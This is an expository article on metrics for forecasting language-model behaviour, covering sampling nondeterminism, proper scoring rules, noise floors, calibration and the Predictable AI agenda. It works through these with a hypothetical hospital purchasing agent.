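# Metrics and assessor models for measuring how predictable language models are

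## Predictors, targets and the kinds of prediction

A language model is a program that continues text, returning a reply to a prompt. In agents built on these models, a reply can also send email, run code or spend money. A model's predictability is how well someone can state in advance what it will do. The target model, or target, is the model or agent whose behavior is being predicted, and the predictor is the person, program or model that makes the forecast. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which set out a research program for the subject, sorts predictors into humans, the target itself, and outside models trained or prompted to predict it.

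A user wants to predict which tasks to give a model, and a provider wants to predict which prompts will draw harmful output. Someone making a deal with a model also has an interest in predicting what it will do. Newcomb's problem in decision theory is an extreme case, where a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and fixes part of the payoff before the agent chooses.

A hospital might run a purchasing agent that must accept or decline suppliers' offers. Suppose a supplier emails an offer of 500 cases of gloves at $94 a case, with delivery in ten days. The hospital has instructed the agent to pay at most $100 a case and require delivery within fourteen days, but the supplier cannot see these instructions. If the agent accepts, it places a binding order through a software tool. The supplier would like to know the agent's decision before sending the offer. The hospital's finance office would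 also like to know, and it has much better access to the agent than the supplier does.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

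Temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "accept" has probability 0.7 and "decline" 0.3 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the figures become 0.84 and 0.16, and at T = 2 they become 0.60 and 0.40. As T falls towards 0 the likelier token takes everything, and "temperature 0" is the convention for always choosing the top token.

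A reply is one draw from a distribution of possible replies, so a single run is weak evidence about that distribution. If an agent accepts a given offer with probability 0.9, there is about a 35% chance that it will accept in all ten of ten runs, and someone who saw only those runs could conclude that it always accepts. *LLMbench* (2026), a workbench for close reading of model output, has a mode that sends one prompt three to twenty times and reports how much the replies differ.

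Language models can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature 0, all on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", produced 80 different texts. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave "New York City". They differed because servers process many users' requests in batches. The batch size varies with traffic and changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can change the result. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 replies matched.

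Hardware differences matter more when the decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities vary across several kinds of graphics processor, and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The hardware therefore hardly matters for an offer that the agent nearly always accepts, but it adds to the sampler's noise when the offer is borderline.

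Testing an agent at temperature 0 would measure the wrong behavior if the deployed agent runs at temperature 1, even if the test were perfectly repeatable. An agent that accepts a certain kind of offer with probability 0.6 at temperature 1 would accept every such offer at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar calculation by Miller, in which the expected score on a true/false test rose from 2/3 to 3/4 when the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0. Evaluators can no longer choose the temperature for some of the newest closed models. According to Anthropic's developer reference, models released after Claude Opus 4.6 reject any temperature other than 1.0, and Microsoft's documentation from 2025 lists both temperature and token probabilities as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models.

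Reasoning models generate a chain of thought before the answer, which OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per reply. Each of those tokens is another draw, and an early difference can change much of what follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that minor rounding differences in early tokens can grow into divergent chains of thought and change accuracy. The probability of the final token therefore doesn't show how much the choice varies between runs. Once the purchasing agent has concluded in its reasoning that the price is fine, "accept" may have a probability close to 1, but in another run the reasoning may focus on delivery risk and give "decline" a probability close to 1.

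### What there is to forecast

Forecasts about the same agent can concern quite different things, and a predictor that is good at one may be useless at another.

| Forecast | For the purchasing agent | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | The reply email, word for word | Comparison of two strings |
| A property of the text | Whether the email names a rival supplier | A rule, or a judge who reads it |
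| A choice among options | Accept or decline | The order log |
| Success or failure | Whether the choice follows the hospital's instructions | The correct answer, if someone knows it |
| A rate over many prompts | The share of over-ceiling offers the agent accepts in a year | A count |

Exact text is the hardest of these to predict and seldom worth attempting. Generative models are useful largely because they write things their users could not have written out beforehand, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that for such systems it makes more sense to forecast "validity indicators", such as correctness or safety, than full behavior. Choices are much easier to check. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) points out that in repeated multiple-choice trials it is trivial to tell whether two runs gave the same answer, because the answer is one letter. With free text, somebody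 has to decide which answers count as the same. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) extracts the final answer from each run and compares only that, so two runs can agree even if no sentence of their reasoning matches.

An agent's choice can be fully predictable even when its exact wording is almost impossible to predict. Suppose the supplier offers the gloves at $60 a case, far below the ceiling. The agent accepts in every run but words its email differently each time. If the email has 40 tokens and each has a probability of 0.8 on average, any one version turns up roughly once in 7,500 runs.

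Suppose the hospital makes the agent reply on a fixed form of twelve tokens, of which eleven are always the same and one is "accepted" or "declined". The supplier offers $99 a case with delivery in "about two weeks", and the instructions do not settle whether that counts as fourteen days. The agent accepts in half of its runs. A predictor can get the eleven fixed tokens right every time but can only guess the decision, which is the only part that matters. Any measurement that averages over tokens will still give this reply a high predictability score.

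Predictions can also be about rates. The finance office might correctly forecast that the agent will accept 2% of over-ceiling offers without being able to say beforehand which ones. That forecast may be all an auditor or an insurer needs, but it is of little use to the supplier, who has made only one offer. Small samples also tend to miss rare behaviors. If the agent does something disastrous on one offer in 5,000, a test of 100 offers has a 98% chance of missing it.

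### What the predictor may have

Access differs as much as the forecasts do.

- The prompt. An outsider seldom has all of it. Besides the latest message, a request to a model can contain a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), definitions of the tools the agent may use, and every earlier turn of the conversation. The supplier knows its own email.
- Records of past behavior, here the offers the agent has accepted and declined. These are enough to train a separate predictor, which will do worst on offers unlike any on record.
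- A copy of the target to run.
- The weights, the numbers that training fixed and that define the model. Whoever holds them can run as many copies as the hardware allows and can also read the model's internal activations while it works.
- The reasoning trace from a run. It looks like the best evidence of all and needs care. Levy and his colleagues collect studies in which planted cues, a user's hint for example, shifted a model's answer without appearing anywhere in its written reasoning. Often there is no trace to read in any case: OpenAI shows users only summaries, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes reasoning blocks whose text is empty by default.
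- The finished output, before anyone acts on it. A content filter works at this point. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls such predictors reactive and those that work before the run anticipative, and notes that judging is easier once the output exists. The finance office could check an acceptance before the order goes through. The supplier, who wants to know before making the offer, has no use for that.

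### Running a copy

The obvious way to predict how a language model will respond to an offer is to try the offer on a copy of the model, which is impossible with a human buyer. A copy with the same weights, full prompt and settings draws its replies from the same distribution as the target, so the predictor doesn't need a theory of how the model works.

A copy of the agent gives the distribution of its choices but doesn't determine its next choice. If the agent accepts an offer with probability 0.7, one run of the copy will match the agent's actual choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. It is better to run the copy many times and forecast the more common answer, acceptance, which will be right 70% of the time. Nobody can do better without knowing the results of the random draws in advance.

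Often a predictor can't get a copy of the model, because the developer of a closed model keeps the weights. An outsider can at most rent the model through the developer's programming interface. This is a smaller barrier than it sounds, since the rented model is the same one and everyone samples from it the same way at a fixed temperature of 1.0. Missing context is a more serious problem. The supplier can rent the hospital's model and still not know the $100 ceiling, the fourteen-day limit or what the agent has read that morning. Long exchanges make prediction harder still, because the run has more places to diverge. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found high unreliability even at temperature 0 and attributes it to small differences that compound over tokens and turns.

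A leaked transcript doesn't fill the gap either. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning and that, on several models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a block of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can use that block. If a stranger replays the conversation, the model continues without its earlier reasoning. The hospital also faces limits. If it uses Claude Opus 5.5 on an account opened since August 31, 2026, it cannot change the price in an earlier message and then continue the conversation with the reasoning that followed. It has to drop that reasoning or start the conversation again.

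Resampling is too expensive for some uses but not for others. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. If a run takes 10,000 tokens, ten reruns of one offer cost $2, and ten reruns for each of 10,000 offers cost $20,000, before any charge for input. Levy and his colleagues call resampling impractical in deployment because it multiplies the price of an already long run, and they are plainly right about a service that answers millions of small questions. But $2 is negligible when deciding on a glove order worth $47,000.

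Some runs also cannot be rehearsed faithfully. If the copy has the real ordering tool and accepts, the hospital buys the gloves during the rehearsal. The finance office can swap in a dummy tool, but the dummy has to return what the real one would have, including stock levels and error messages, or the copy will be answering a different prompt.

### Task accuracy and hit rate

Task accuracy is the share of tasks the target gets right, while hit rate is the share of the predictor's forecasts that come true. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same distinction between the "base problem", which the AI system solves, and the "alt problem" of forecasting how well it will do. It notes that a model that always fails is fully predictable.

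The agent that does its task best can be the hardest to predict. Suppose the hospital's agent receives 100 offers, of which 60 meet its instructions. If it accepts everything, its task accuracy is 60%, and a predictor who always says "accept" has a hit rate of 100%. If it reliably does the opposite of its instructions, its task accuracy is zero, and anyone who knows the instructions can forecast every choice. If it follows the instructions but slips at random on one offer in ten, its task accuracy is 90%, and the best hit rate anyone can expect is also 90%.

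The hit rate also depends on whether the predictor is forecasting the agent's choice or its success. For the agent that accepts everything, forecasting the choice takes no skill, but forecasting success requires working out which offers meet the instructions, which is the agent's own task. For the careful agent with random slips, a predictor that always forecasts success scores 90% without distinguishing between offers, so a hit rate needs a baseline for comparison.

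Real agents show a similar gap between capability and reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into consistency across runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure, and safety, and measures 15 models on two benchmarks. Recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in February 2026, so its figures describe only the models of that time, but task accuracy on a benchmark was then no guide to how well anyone could predict an agent's behavior.

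## Scoring a predictor's forecasts

A predictor can name the answer it expects ("accept" or "decline") or give a probability. The simplest score for named answers is the hit rate, h/N, where h is the number of forecasts that come true out of N.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent accepts every offer with probability 0.9. A supplier who always guesses "accept" has an expected hit rate of 90%, the best possible. But hit rate doesn't measure how sure the supplier was. A supplier who thinks acceptance is 90% likely gets the same hit rate as one who thinks it is certain, even though the second is overconfident.

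Scores for probabilities pick up this difference. Let p be the forecast probability that the agent accepts, and let y be 1 if it accepts and 0 if it declines. Then, summing over N offers,

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

log score = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The log score, or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both the log score and the Brier score. If an agent accepts 90 of 100 offers, a forecast of 0.9 every time has a Brier score of 0.09 (the average of 90 squared errors of 0.01 and ten of 0.81), and a forecast of 1.0 every time has a Brier score of 0.10. The log score is 0.33 for the first forecast and infinite for the second, because the second gave a probability of zero to declines that happened.

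Scoring conventions vary between papers. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add up the squared errors for both outcomes of a yes/no forecast, which doubles the Brier score, and flip the sign so that higher is better. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus the Brier score. Some authors take logarithms to base 2, which gives the log score in bits.

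### What makes a scoring rule proper

These scores come from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score.

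The average absolute error, |p − y|, is not a proper score, because a forecaster can lower her expected error by exaggerating. Suppose she believes that the agent will accept with probability 0.7. Reporting p gives her an expected error of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is 0.42 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. Gneiting and Raftery reject the "linear score", a reward equal to the probability placed on the outcome, for the same reason.

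Squaring the error removes the incentive. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. Gneiting and Raftery class hit rate as proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has the same expected hit rate whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99.

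### The noise floor

The expected log loss splits in a similar way. Let q(x) be the true probability of each possible outcome x and p(x) the forecast. Writing ln p(x) as ln q(x) − ln(q(x)/p(x)) gives

−Σ q(x) ln p(x) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x) + Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the target's distribution, which measures how random the target's choice is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and forecast distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they match. The formula also covers agents with more than two options, such as one that can make a counter-offer. Waghmare and Ziegel write the expected value of any scoring rule as an entropy plus a divergence, and for a proper rule the divergence can't be negative.

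The entropy term is the noise floor, the best expected score that any predictor can reach. For an agent that accepts an offer with probability 0.7, the floor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on the Brier score and 0.61 on the log score, even for a predictor that can rerun a perfect copy of the agent without limit. A predictor that knows nothing about the agent and forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25 and 0.69, so on this offer perfect knowledge of the agent improves the Brier score by only 0.04.

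Over many offers, the floor is the average of q(1 − q), which the overall acceptance rate doesn't determine. An agent that accepts each offer with probability 0.7 has a floor of 0.21, but one that always accepts a particular 70% of the offers and always declines the rest has a floor of zero, because a good enough predictor could learn which offers it accepts.

The floor also depends on when the forecast is made. The figures above apply to forecasts made before the run begins. Someone who has read the first half of the agent's reasoning has already seen some of the random draws and can beat those figures.

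### Baselines and the skill score

When a predictor names an outcome, the usual baseline is the majority guess, which always forecasts the more common one. If an agent accepts 90% of offers, a predictor with a hit rate of 91% beats this baseline by one percentage point. When a predictor gives probabilities, the equivalent baseline is to forecast the overall acceptance rate b every time, which has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast.

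The skill score measures how far a predictor has moved from the baseline towards the best possible score:

skill = (S − S_ref) / (S_opt − S_ref)

S is the predictor's average score, S_ref the baseline's and S_opt that of an ideal forecast. Skill is 0 for a predictor that matches the baseline, 1 for an ideal one, and negative for one that does worse. Gneiting and Raftery note that the ideal forecast usually gives probability 1 to whatever happens, so S_opt is 0 for the Brier score.

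Setting S_opt to zero is often too strict for a language model. Suppose the agent accepts 90% of offers, so the baseline scores 0.09, and a predictor scores 0.06. With S_opt at zero, the predictor's skill is 0.33. But if the noise floor is 0.05, the predictor could have improved on the baseline by at most 0.04. It improved by 0.03, so its skill relative to the floor is 0.75.

Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy (1973), who showed that forecasters can improve their Brier skill score by hedging, though the gain becomes negligible as forecasts accumulate. An evaluator can avoid this problem by setting the baseline from earlier records.

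Raw Brier scores are also awkward to compare across targets because their scale depends on the target's success rate. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for predictors of language model success, and add Winkler's rescaled version of the score.

### Calibration and refinement

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that the agent accepts 80% of the offers to which the predictor gives 0.8. The standard way to measure this is to sort the forecasts into bins and compare, in each bin, the average forecast with the share of offers accepted:

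calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − p̄_b|

Bin b contains n_b forecasts, with average forecast p̄_b and acceptance rate ȳ_b. The result depends on how the forecasts are binned. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. With ten bins, most of the forecasts look slightly too low. For example, it rained on 8 of the 15 occasions when the forecast was between 40% and 49%. Two bins hide most of this pattern. Very narrow bins are unreliable because each holds too few forecasts to estimate a frequency well.

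A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still have no practical value. If the agent accepts 90% of offers, forecasting 0.9 every time gives a calibration error of zero but doesn't show which offers the agent will accept. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) makes the same point about medical predictions and recommends strictly proper scores instead. Calibration error on its own isn't strictly proper, because a forecaster who knows a great deal about each offer isn't penalized for reporting only the average acceptance rate.

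The Brier and log scores each split into a calibration part and a refinement part. The calibration part is the loss from stating the wrong probability for a group of offers, and the refinement part is the loss that would remain if every stated probability were right for its group. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the refinement part further into the loss from information missing from the forecast and the uncertainty that no forecast could remove.

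Suppose half the offers give an exact delivery date, and the agent accepts these with probability 0.9. The other half give the delivery time as "about two weeks", and the agent accepts these with probability 0.3. A predictor who looks only at the price predicts a 0.7 chance of acceptance for every offer. The predictor's expected Brier score is 0.25, which breaks down as follows.

| Part of the score | Size | Where it comes from |
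|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.01 | The agent accepts 60% of these offers and the forecast was 70%: (0.7 − 0.6)² |
| Lost information | 0.09 | The true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.3, each lie 0.3 from their average: 0.3² |
| Noise floor | 0.15 | The average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7 |

The split is useful because the parts differ in whether and how a predictor can reduce them. Given a list of past forecasts and outcomes, the predictor can remove the miscalibration by replacing 0.7 with 0.6. Silva Filho and colleagues review many methods for learning such a correction from held-out data. To recover the lost information, the predictor has to read the delivery terms, and no predictor can remove the noise.

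Which variation counts as noise depends on the information the predictor has. If the agent's acceptance depends on an instruction that only the hospital knows, the supplier's floor is higher than 0.15, and it cannot get its score as low as the hospital's however well it uses its own data.

### When the measures disagree

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is the ability to give higher forecasts to the offers that the agent will accept. Take every pair made up of one accepted offer and one declined offer:

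AUROC = (pairs where the accepted offer has the higher forecast + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs)

A random predictor gets an AUROC of about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever share of offers the agent accepts. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

Hit rate, Brier score and AUROC measure different things, so they can rank predictors differently. Suppose an agent accepts 50 of 100 offers and three analysts each forecast all 100 decisions.

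- Ana uses only 0 and 1. She gives 1 to 50 offers, of which the agent accepts 42, and 0 to the other 50, of which it accepts 8.
- Ben gives 0.9 to 30 offers, 0.6 to 20, 0.4 to 20 and 0.1 to 30, and the agent accepts exactly those shares of each group.
- Carla gives 0.9 to 50 offers, of which the agent accepts 45, and 0.7 to the other 50, of which it accepts 5.

| | Hit rate | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC |
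|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84% | 0.16 | infinite | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Ben | 78% | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Carla | 50% | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Ana has the best hit rate, Ben the best Brier score and Carla the best AUROC. Ben is wrong more often than Ana, but most of his wrong forecasts are 0.6s and 0.4s, which the Brier score penalizes lightly, while each of Ana's sixteen mistakes gets the maximum penalty. Carla's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 she would get by saying 0.5 every time. But she separates accepted offers from declined ones better than either colleague, and her only fault is saying 0.7 for offers the agent nearly always declines. If she learned from earlier records to say 0.1 for those offers, her hit rate would be 90% and her Brier score 0.09, and her AUROC would stay at 0.90.

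Two strictly proper scores can disagree about which forecaster is better. Ana beats Carla on the Brier score but loses to her on the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and they see no solution except to choose the score that suits the application.

The same thing happens with real predictors, though less dramatically. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) compares models that predict breast cancer. A model built from decision trees had a lower AUROC than a logistic regression (0.574 against 0.601) but a slightly better log loss (0.155 against 0.156), because it was better calibrated. The log losses are nearly equal, so this mainly shows that better calibration can make up for weaker discrimination.

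### Scores as losses to someone who acts

Knowing what the forecast is for helps in choosing between Ana, Ben and Carla. Suppose the supplier must decide whether to reserve stock before it sends an offer. If it reserves the stock and the agent declines, it loses $400. If it doesn't and the agent accepts, rush delivery costs $100. If p is the probability that the agent accepts, reserving is worthwhile when 400(1 − p) is less than 100p, so when p is above 0.8. In general, the threshold is the cost of acting wrongly divided by the combined cost of the two mistakes. A supplier with the costs reversed would reserve stock at any probability above 0.2.

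Hit rate uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, which is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. It is still the most popular measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that more than half of the papers at two of the conferences used hit rate, while fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or another proper scoring rule.

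The Brier score is an average over all possible thresholds. Let c be a supplier's threshold, and scale the costs so that a wasted reservation costs c and a missed one costs 1 − c. If the agent accepts, the supplier loses 1 − c whenever its threshold was above the forecast p. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, this loss is (1 − p)²/2. If the agent declines, the supplier loses c whenever its threshold was at or below p, and the average is p²/2. Either way the average loss is half the squared error. (Flores and colleagues state the result without the half, which makes no difference to a ranking.)

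Gneiting and Raftery set out the general theorem, which they credit to Schervish (1989). Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted sum of losses at different probability thresholds, so choosing a score means choosing the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which becomes very large near 0 and 1.

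The log score is better suited to rare disasters than the Brier score. Suppose the agent does something disastrous on one offer in 5,000. A predictor that says this will never happen has an expected Brier score of 0.0002, and one that gives the correct probability scores 0.00019996, a difference too small to detect in a test. On the log score, the first predictor gets infinity and the second about 0.0019. The choice between them matters to a finance office that will leave the agent unsupervised only if the risk is below one in 10,000, because the first forecast meets that limit and the correct one does not.

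For users who know roughly where their thresholds lie, Flores and colleagues propose a Brier score averaged over only that range. Their example is tamoxifen, which doctors offer to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a threshold that guidelines set anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had a worse ordinary Brier score than the untuned version (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its average loss was about 18% lower within the range that matters to doctors.

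AUROC suits decisions where only the ranking of the forecasts matters. If the hospital's finance office can review only twenty orders a day, it will review the twenty with the highest forecast risk, whatever the probabilities are. Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC for such cases when the limit on reviews varies. If the office can review as many orders as it likes, AUROC no longer measures what the office cares about.

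### Estimating the floor from repeated runs

Anyone who has the target model and its full prompt can estimate the noise floor directly by rerunning the choice to see how random it is. Weather forecasters can't do this, because they see each day's weather only once.

The obvious way to estimate the floor is to run each offer K times, take the share of acceptances q̂, and average q̂(1 − q̂) over the offers. With few runs, this estimate tends to be too low, because its expected value is the true floor times (K − 1)/K. For an offer the agent accepts 70% of the time, the true floor is 0.21, but the estimate averages 0.189 with ten runs and 0.168 with five. With one run it is always zero, which makes the agent look perfectly predictable.

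Multiplying by K/(K − 1) corrects the bias. The result equals half the share of pairs of runs that disagree, since two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). Waghmare and Ziegel also compare distinct pairs to get an unbiased estimator for a wider family of scores. Once the bias is gone, errors on single offers average out, so testing many offers a few times each is efficient. With two runs on each of 1,000 offers like the 70/30 one, the estimated floor has a standard error of about 0.008.

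Uncorrected estimates make a target look more consistent than it is. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task by (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is its success rate over K runs. This equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), or one minus four times the Brier floor, and ranges from 0 to 1. They note that their formula uses the biased variance estimate. For a task that the agent completes 70% of the time, the true value is 0.16, but the expected estimate from five runs is 0.33.

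The floor for the log score is harder to estimate. With five runs of a 70/30 offer, the entropy of the observed shares averages 0.49 instead of the true 0.61, and no simple factor corrects this bias for every q.

Small samples also hurt predictors that work by running a copy of the target. A predictor that runs the copy m times and forecasts the share of acceptances has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q)(1 + 1/m). For the 70/30 offer this is 0.42 with one run and 0.231 with ten, about 0.02 above the floor of 0.21. The log score can penalize small samples much more heavily. If all ten runs accept, as can easily happen with an agent that accepts 90% of the time, the predictor forecasts 1.0, and its loss is infinite if the agent refuses the real offer. A common remedy is to add one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary refusal to the count, which turns ten out of ten into a forecast of 11/12,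 or about 0.92.

Estimating the floor too low makes every predictor appear to have more room to improve than it does. If a predictor's score stays well below a corrected floor over thousands of forecasts, the most likely explanation is a leak, meaning that the predictor had access to the outcomes or to part of the run that produced them.

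## The predictable AI research agenda

Researchers in Cambridge and Valencia launched the "Predictable AI" initiative with a one-day meeting on March 8, 2023. AEPIA's *Predictable AI*, an announcement from the Spanish association for artificial intelligence, describes the initiative's two aims: anticipating how an AI system will behave in particular conditions, and finding patterns that show where the field is heading. CSER's *Predictable AI*, the program from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists speakers from DeepMind, Microsoft Research and the European Commission. In October 2023, fifteen researchers submitted *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* to a journal, which published a much revised version in January 2026.

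The paper's central claim is that foreseeing when an AI system will work should take priority over raising its average performance. The outcomes to be foreseen are called validity indicators, and they are measurable, such as whether an answer is correct or an action is safe. Computer scientists have traditionally wanted programs that are provably correct, and machine learning researchers have settled for systems that are probably correct, or right often enough on average. The agenda calls for systems that are "predictably valid", so that somebody can tell beforehand which inputs they will handle well.

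This problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same system can excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at a basic task. A high average score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a system will succeed at a given task.

### Six cars with the same average

The paper's main example is six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, that all complete 62.5% of their journeys successfully but differ in when they fail. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, car B's on how foggy it is, and those of cars C and D on a combination of the two. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern in either feature, and may follow no pattern at all.

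Suppose, to simplify, that car A always succeeds on the straighter 62.5% of roads and always fails on the rest. A predictor that knows the road gets a perfect Brier score of 0. If car E fails at random on 37.5% of journeys, the best possible expected score is 0.625 × 0.375 ≈ 0.23. Car A's owner can avoid every failure by driving the winding roads herself, while car E's owner has to accept the failures or not use the car.

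The six cars have equal averages, so the example supports only the claim that predictability is worth having when performance is the same. Whether it should come before performance depends on the cost of failure. Suppose a seventh car succeeds on 90% of journeys and fails at random on the others, and driving a journey yourself costs $10 in lost time. Car A's owner drives on 37.5% of journeys and loses $3.75 per journey on average, while the seventh car's owner loses a tenth of the cost of a failure. If somebody is able to take over the driving, Car A is the better choice when a failure costs more than $37.50, which a crash certainly does and a wrong turn probably doesn't.

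### The definition of unpredictability

The paper defines unpredictability, Q, as the lowest expected score that any predictor in a given family can reach. For one system, one user and one task instance at a time, the formula is

Q(p, ℰ, F_b) = min 𝔼[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)]

where the minimum is over every predictor p̂ in the family F_b.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the hospital's purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
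| i | The task instance | One supplier's offer |
| s | The AI system | The agent, with its instructions and tools |
| u | The user | The finance office |
| ℰ | The distribution that i, s and u come from | The offers the agent receives in a year |
| V, v | The validity indicator, and the value it takes | 1 if the decision follows the instructions, 0 if not |
| p | The true probability of each value of V | The agent's real chance of deciding this offer correctly |
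| p̂ | A predictor's estimate of p | A program's forecast after reading the offer |
| F_b | The predictors available on a budget b | Programs that use at most b features of the offer |
| S | A strictly proper score, where lower is better | The Brier score |
| 𝔼 | The average over draws from ℰ and p | The average score over many offers |

Suppose four in five offers give an exact delivery date, and the agent decides these correctly 99% of the time. The rest say "about two weeks", and it decides these correctly half the time. A predictor with no features can only forecast the overall success rate, 89.2%, which gives a Brier score of 0.096. A predictor with one feature, whether the date is exact, scores 0.058. So Q is 0.096 on a budget of zero features and 0.058 on a budget of one. If nothing else about the offers affects the agent's success, 0.058 is the noise floor, and a larger budget won't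 lower Q.

Likewise, one feature is enough to make Q low for cars A and B, while cars C and D need two. A larger budget of the same kind doesn't help with E and F, because simple functions of fog and winding roads can't describe where those cars fail.

### Framing a forecast

A predictor for the alt problem estimates the probability of success directly from the instance, system and user, without working out what the system will do. The authors contrast this with Guaranteed Safe AI, a research program that models a system's outputs, their effects on the world and the value of those effects. The alt problem doesn't require modeling the outputs or their effects, which the authors consider harder. Its predictor can also use information that the target system doesn't have, such as whether stronger systems have failed on the same task.

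The formula above applies to anticipative predictors, which make their predictions before the run. Reactive predictors also see the output, o, so they estimate p̂(V | i, o, s, u). In the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, predictors aren't allowed to read the target's output, partly so that a persuasive answer can't mislead them, but they may read the target's internal activations on the prompt.

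Forecasts also differ in granularity. A predictor that gives the probability of a correct decision on each offer can add up those probabilities to forecast the number of correct decisions in a year. The paper's "batch level" covers such aggregate forecasts, including benchmark averages. According to the paper, forecasting rare events takes more than extrapolating an average.

The prediction horizon, h, is how far ahead the forecast is made. The paper's full definition replaces the single instance with a history of past instances, systems, users, outputs and validity scores, and the goal is to predict validity h steps later. An operator of a fleet of cars could use this to estimate the chance that a car's next trip will succeed, given that its last five did. Long tasks matter here because errors accumulate. The paper cites work on software agents whose chance of success falls along a smooth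 curve the longer a human expert would need for the task. It attributes the curve to a roughly similar chance of failure at each step. An agent that fails 1% of the time at each step completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time.

### The validity envelope

An unreliable system can still be useful if people know where it works. The paper calls that region the validity envelope and defines it as the largest part of ℰ in which expected validity is at least ω and the predictor's expected loss is at most σ. The published formula uses the predictor's own estimate of expected validity, so the limit on loss stops an overconfident predictor from including all of ℰ in the envelope.

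Both conditions are averages, so a region can meet them even if it includes some offers that would fail on their own. Suppose the hospital sets ω at 0.98 and σ at 0.03. The offers with exact delivery dates, at 99%, pass. But the largest region that passes also includes some of the vague offers, because the average stays above 0.98 until they make up about 2% of the total. The agent's decisions on those offers would be no better than a coin flip. An office that cares about every order should set a minimum forecast for each offer instead.

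The paper's example of rejecting tasks uses such a threshold. Four versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had to convert messy data into a standard format, and a small predictor estimated their chance of success on each item. The researchers rejected items with an estimated chance below 1%. This removed 46% of the failures and only 1.5% of the correct answers, raising accuracy on the remaining items from 55.2% to 69.2%.

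### Who makes the forecast

The agenda considers three sources of forecasts: people, the target itself and an external model.

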